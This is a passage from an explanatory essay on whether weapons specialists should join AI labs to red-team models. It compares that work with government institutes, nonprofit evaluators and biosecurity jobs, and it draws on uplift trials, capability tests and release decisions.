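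The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, verifies that countries keep to the treaty banning chemical weapons. But Sofi points out that it can't make a private company hand over its test results or consult it before releasing a model. He compares the labs' new specialists to treaty inspectors who answer to a chief executive instead of to governments. The company can overrule them for commercial reasons or let them go. Laws such as SB 53 require labs to publish their general plans for managing risk, but none of those he reviewed deals specifically with weapons tests.

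Anthropic told the BBC in March that the post resembled others it had created in sensitive fields. In July it gave Axios a fuller defence, saying that such experts stress-test its systems before release. That is a good reason to employ specialists, but it doesn't answer Hare's point, because a company can test its models thoroughly and still keep the results to itself.

A better reply is that outsiders see some of the work. Anthropic has had the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit METR test its models, and US nuclear weapons staff spent a year red-teaming Claude. In September 2026, the company published evidence of possible misuse of its models for biological weapons, which it said no company had done before (Zimmermann 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). So "out of sight" is too strong,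 but Hare is right about the lack of rules, since Anthropic chose to make these disclosures and could stop.

It is less clear what one chemist should do about it. Turning down the job wouldn't create an inspectorate, and labs would release the models anyway, with one fewer expert checking them. Sofi describes his criticism as structural and thinks the people taking these jobs are probably capable professionals doing important work. He also argues that labs have studied chemical, explosive and radiological attacks much less systematically than pandemics, which if anything strengthens the case for a chemist to join.

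His complaint that the labs' specialists have no government counterparts with similar technical depth is a reason to work in government instead. The complaint seems overstated for nuclear weapons, given the work on Claude, but he may be right about chemistry. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* argues that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, and proposes a standing forum of AI developers and outside security experts. Such a forum would need people in government who can follow what the companies say, but Axios found talent heading for the private sector.

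### Government institutes and outside evaluators

80,000 Hours puts the British and American institutes among the best alternatives to a lab. They have both research and policy posts, and their staff have no stake in any one model's success. They can't match the labs' pay, which is a drawback for the applicant, but it also makes recruiting harder, so one more virologist may make a bigger difference there. Citizenship matters more than at a company, since governments are often reluctant to give security work to foreigners.

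Daily work at nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio is closer to work at an AI lab. A specialist there can build tests that several companies use without depending on one of them for a salary. The drawback is that the labs control access to their models, and whether outsiders can test a model as well as insiders is disputed. A specialist who mainly wants to influence one company's release decisions is still better placed inside that company. Someone who wants to be able to criticise all of the labs has good reason to prefer an institute or a nonprofit.

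### Biosecurity without the AI

A biologist can also work on stopping outbreaks. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* describes work such as sequencing the genetic material in sewage and airport samples to spot a new pathogen early, disinfecting public spaces with far-ultraviolet light, designing cheaper respirators, and persuading governments to stockpile protective equipment. A respirator works equally well against a natural virus, a laboratory leak and an attack planned with a chatbot, even one from a company that employs no biologists. 80,000 Hours considers this field less speculative than AI safety and easier to make progress in, though it ranks AI as the more pressing problem.

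It advises experienced people to look for work that makes the best use of what they already know. They may need to change research area or learn something new, but they seldom need to retrain from scratch. That favours a detection project for a virologist who knows sequencing, and a health security agency for one who has advised ministers. The advice doesn't rule out an AI lab, because writing virology tests for a model also uses existing knowledge.

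Experienced people also have plenty of other vacancies. 80,000 Hours counted 287 biosecurity vacancies on its job board for 2025. It had labelled 133 for people with at least five years' experience and 113 for people with less, and the other 41 were open to both groups. The count shows what employers asked for, not whom they hired, and 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. It may understate the demand for experience, since senior candidates can also apply for some of the junior posts.

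In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues fund new biosecurity organisations, argued that many people in AI safety should move into biosecurity. She thought biology was far more neglected and had more straightforward work to do, such as pathogen detection, stockpiles and sterilisation, although she put the chance of an existential catastrophe at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She said she relied largely on a colleague for the biology figure.

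Cotra was addressing generalists, people good at operations, research or writing, and her argument applies to specialists only in part. If biosecurity is so short of people that AI staff should switch to it, a biologist already working on detection has a reason to stay. But she also said a background in biology was less necessary than people might assume, and singled out mechanical engineering, materials science and physics. 80,000 Hours finds the field short of founders, managers and people who can manufacture at scale. A virologist could therefore be easier to replace on a respirator project than on a test of a model's virology. A chemist or nuclear physicist who likes building equipment might fit the respirator project better than they expect.

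The main argument for choosing a lab over these alternatives is speed. A sewage monitoring network can take years to build, while a specialist at a lab may be able to fix a weak safeguard before the next release. This argument depends on how much influence the specialist has over the release, so the duties in the contract matter a great deal.

### What a mid-career move costs

Anthropic's cyber researchers must live in San Francisco, and Anthropic listed its conventional weapons post in Washington, though the chemical weapons post was "remote friendly" (Konrad, 2026). Google DeepMind's chemist gets only a twelve-month contract. Fellowships are riskier still for people with established careers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to ask established professionals to leave their jobs and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme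 with no guarantee of stable work afterwards. One reader replied that the hardship might help select committed people, but conceded that family responsibilities would stop some of them too.

Labs' limits on publishing are partly documented. Carlini left Google over such limits, and Anthropic kept the details of its 2023 biology findings secret. It is fairly safe to infer that a biologist who spends three years on confidential tests will have few publications when applying for a professorship.

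Scientists who join a red team may also lose their laboratory and security clearance, though this too is an inference. A scientist who resigns will usually give up bench space, equipment and students, and an AI lab that tests chatbots has little reason to replace them. A clearance generally depends on having a job that requires one. Losing it could limit later work in biosecurity policy, where 80,000 Hours considers the ability to get and keep a clearance useful and sometimes essential.

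80,000 Hours warns that specialists who leave a lab may find governments and independent evaluators wary of them, especially if they still hold equity, but it names nobody who was turned away. Lab experience could equally make a specialist more attractive to an institute that needs to understand how the companies work. It is harder to predict how universities would treat someone who wants to return, so a tenured scientist considering a lab job should ask for a year's leave before offering to resign.

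## The factual questions that divide the two sides

Whether joining a lab is worth these drawbacks is partly a factual question. The case for joining rests on the assumptions that specialists still know things that models don't, that companies act on their test results, and that outsiders couldn't do the work as well. There is some evidence on each point, most of it from the past two years.

### Does a specialist still add anything when models outscore specialists?

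If specialists have nothing left to add, a biologist at a lab would be checking the work of a system that knows more virology than they do, and would probably be more useful in pandemic prevention. If specialists can still see mistakes that models and novices miss, labs will need them more as models improve, because the mistakes will be harder to spot.

The main evidence that specialists are falling behind comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. In the recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking all the true ones and none of the false ones. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

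Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.1% for the experts. Models that anyone can download also do well. Reflection, which makes one of them, tested 13 on the 107 questions without images for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts had scored 21.1%. A specialist at Anthropic or OpenAI has no control over the safeguards on those models, which somewhat weakens the case for working there.

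All-or-nothing marking understates how much the experts know. Suppose a question has seven statements and mistakes are independent. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. A model that is right 92% of the time gets 0.92⁷, or about 56%. The model is still ahead, but the experts' score is consistent with judging about four in five statements correctly.

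A high score doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, yet Reflection rated its effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited. The company had an interest in that rating, but an experiment with human participants gives the rating some support.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models without the usual safety filters. The novices got safety training and a short course on using models, but no instruction in biology. Together, their tasks resembled the work of producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

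Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with models having any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to making it more than two and a half times as high.

So few people succeeded that two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, or about 14 people against 31. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such groups by five or six people, so a gap of 17 would have stood out. At the completion rate they saw, models that doubled people's chances would have produced about 10 completions against 5. Chance typically shifts that difference by nearly four people, so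 it could easily hide a real gap of five. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The secondary results lean towards a moderate benefit from using models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

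Models have helped more in trials that ended with a written plan. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan a hypothetical weapons acquisition. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would have made the protocol fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and ten with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

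The model also wrote five protocols without a biologist, and they averaged 4.0 errors. The groups were small, but general training in biology seems to have added little to what the model could do alone. However, the graders found at least three fatal errors in each of the model's own five protocols.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted Anthropic's results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders thought reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The highest-rated one came from a team of experts on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, so expertise still seemed to help even with the strongest model available.

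Laboratory trials have been less favourable to models from the start. Anthropic ran one with eight people in 2024 and saw no benefit from Claude, though the people without it did surprisingly well on fairly basic tasks.

Written tests and laboratory trials can disagree without either being wrong. Experts write test questions in the correct technical terms and include the facts that matter, while a novice at a bench doesn't know which facts matter or when an answer is wrong. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, models often suggested the wrong materials, so participants with models requested materials sooner but were right about as often as those without. Some skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Poor use of the models may explain part of the result, since 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though heavier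 users did no better. Models have improved since mid-2025, and a repeat of the trial could well produce a different result.

Interpreting such results takes both a laboratory biologist and a statistician, and neither should be too confident. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a completion rate of 12% without models, about twice the real figure, and 27% with them, about five times the real figure. Someone who has taught beginners might have guessed better than someone who has only worked with other experts.

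Narrow expertise matters too. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas the user knew least about, though one warned that people may simply fail to notice its mistakes there. So the evidence favours jobs in which a specialist designs trials and looks for the fatal flaw in a convincing plan. A job that consists mainly of writing exam questions is less likely to be worth taking, at least in virology.

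### Do findings change what a company does?

A specialist whose findings change how a company releases a model can prevent harm directly, which would justify considerable personal sacrifice. If the company only uses the findings to defend decisions it has already made, the same person would do more good at a regulator or an institute that publishes its results.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest case of a test leading to action. Its policy at the time required it to decide whether each new model needed the protections tied to a particular threshold. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 included planning trials, expert red teaming and several sets of virology tasks. After these tests, Anthropic still could not rule out the danger, so it turned on its stronger protections, including classifiers that monitor questions and answers and block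 a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic called the step precautionary because the tests had shown only that the model might be dangerous.

The specialists' role here is fairly clear, since they marked the plans and wrote the virology questions. It is harder to tell who inside the company argued for the protections, or whether anyone argued against them.

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. During testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, mostly organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for security work. The Frontier Red Team ran the hacking tests, and outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model.

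Anthropic's safety policy didn't require any of this. It is encouraging that a finding changed the company's plans without a rule to force it, but Anthropic was also free to decide otherwise. The restriction on models of this ability lasted about nine weeks, which gave defenders a head start. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that a model of the same class was available to everyone, with safeguards on sensitive topics.

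The third decision, in November 2026, was to leave things as they were. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, like its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the higher threshold, the one for novel weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches that threshold if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of such weapons. Anthropic kept the existing division, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), under which the public gets the model with strong biology and cyber safeguards and only vetted organisations get the more permissive form.

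Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but not with how Anthropic reached it. He thought the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, and he wanted to know what result would have triggered the threshold. Each model does slightly better than the last, so no single result looks alarming. He argued that someone will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses, and said, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

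His complaint about missing numbers is only partly fair. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had over a dozen experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. It would have seriously considered whether the model had reached the higher threshold if at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. Nobody did, and the median was 2. So at least one test had a numerical trigger in April, even if the overall decision remained a matter of judgement.

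The worry about a sudden change is harder to answer. A lab usually tests a model before releasing it, but users may find a better way to combine it with other tools months later, when there is no new model to assess. Specialists could help by retesting released models, if the company gives them time.

The specialists are also gaining influence, though not authority. Anthropic admitted in April that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests, which left the company more dependent on subjective opinion. Its subject experts write up their findings and colleagues comment on them, but one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision and can overrule an expert's opinion more easily than a failed test.

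All three decisions come from one company, Anthropic, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from its own documents. A case in which specialists objected and lost might never become public. The record does support the conclusion that Anthropic has responded to strong findings, at some commercial cost. A specialist with an ambiguous finding has less reason to expect a response.

### Can the work be done from outside?

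If outsiders can run the same tests with the same access as lab staff, a specialist can do this work without holding equity in a lab or accepting its confidentiality terms. Otherwise, turning down a lab job means giving up some of the most useful work.

In cybersecurity, outsiders have done very well. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's easier network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

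Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. But the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result is strong evidence of the model's abilities, but only weak evidence that a criminal could use the public version to hack a well-defended company.

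Security tests suit outsiders partly because they are easy to repeat. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions, because a 78% rate would produce twelve straight successes only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The study by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and 153 people, and its result was much less certain.

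The institute can also speak to the public directly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after the institute published its results, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. The institute has less influence over the model itself, because GPT-6.2 Astra was already in public use when the results appeared, and a test with the safeguards off normally needs the developer's cooperation.

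OpenAI's staff had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company then expanded its safeguard testing. An employee could have worked on that response before the public knew there was a problem.

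Biologists outside the labs can run serious trials too. Hong and most of the trial's other researchers worked at Active Site, an organisation in Massachusetts, and still had access to models without the usual safety filters. They did have some ties to the industry. One of the two funders on their advisory board was the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the labs, and Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a study of this kind through the forum. But the funders could only comment on the design, with no authority over it, and the main result did little to promote the models.

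Labs need outside specialists to test their models for nuclear weapons risks because the relevant information is secret. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that the National Nuclear Security Administration began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

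The agency had only a limited view of how the resulting classifier worked in practice. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the partners tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, to protect users' privacy. If half of those prompts were harmless, finding no false alarms among them would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 2%, or 20,000 wrongly flagged conversations in every million. Only Anthropic could measure the actual rate, because no one else had the real conversations.

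Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier has much value. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. A model might still help someone by assembling public information, and a classifier could catch that. Judging how much this matters falls to people with security clearances, who can't publish their evidence.

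The agency isn't a wholly disinterested judge, either. Its work with Anthropic was also meant to find ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic also does research with the agency's parent, the Department of Energy, and hopes to do more.

| Where the specialist works | Access to models | Classified knowledge | Independence | Power over release |
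|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab | Throughout development, with safeguards on or off | Not usable in company tests | Depends on the company for salary and often equity | Advises the executives who decide |
| UK AI Security Institute | Versions with safeguards off, if the company cooperates | Possible help from the National Cyber Security Centre | No financial stake in a model | No known veto, but can publish |
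| US nuclear security agency | Selected Claude models in a top secret environment | Can use its own | Parent department is also a partner of Anthropic | No known veto, but shapes and checks a safeguard |

The institute's tests are as demanding as any the labs have described, so for a security specialist, the choice between working inside or outside a lab now mostly affects timing and influence. A biologist outside the labs can run slow laboratory trials that a company with frequent releases may not wait for, but will seldom be present when the company decides what to do about a new model.
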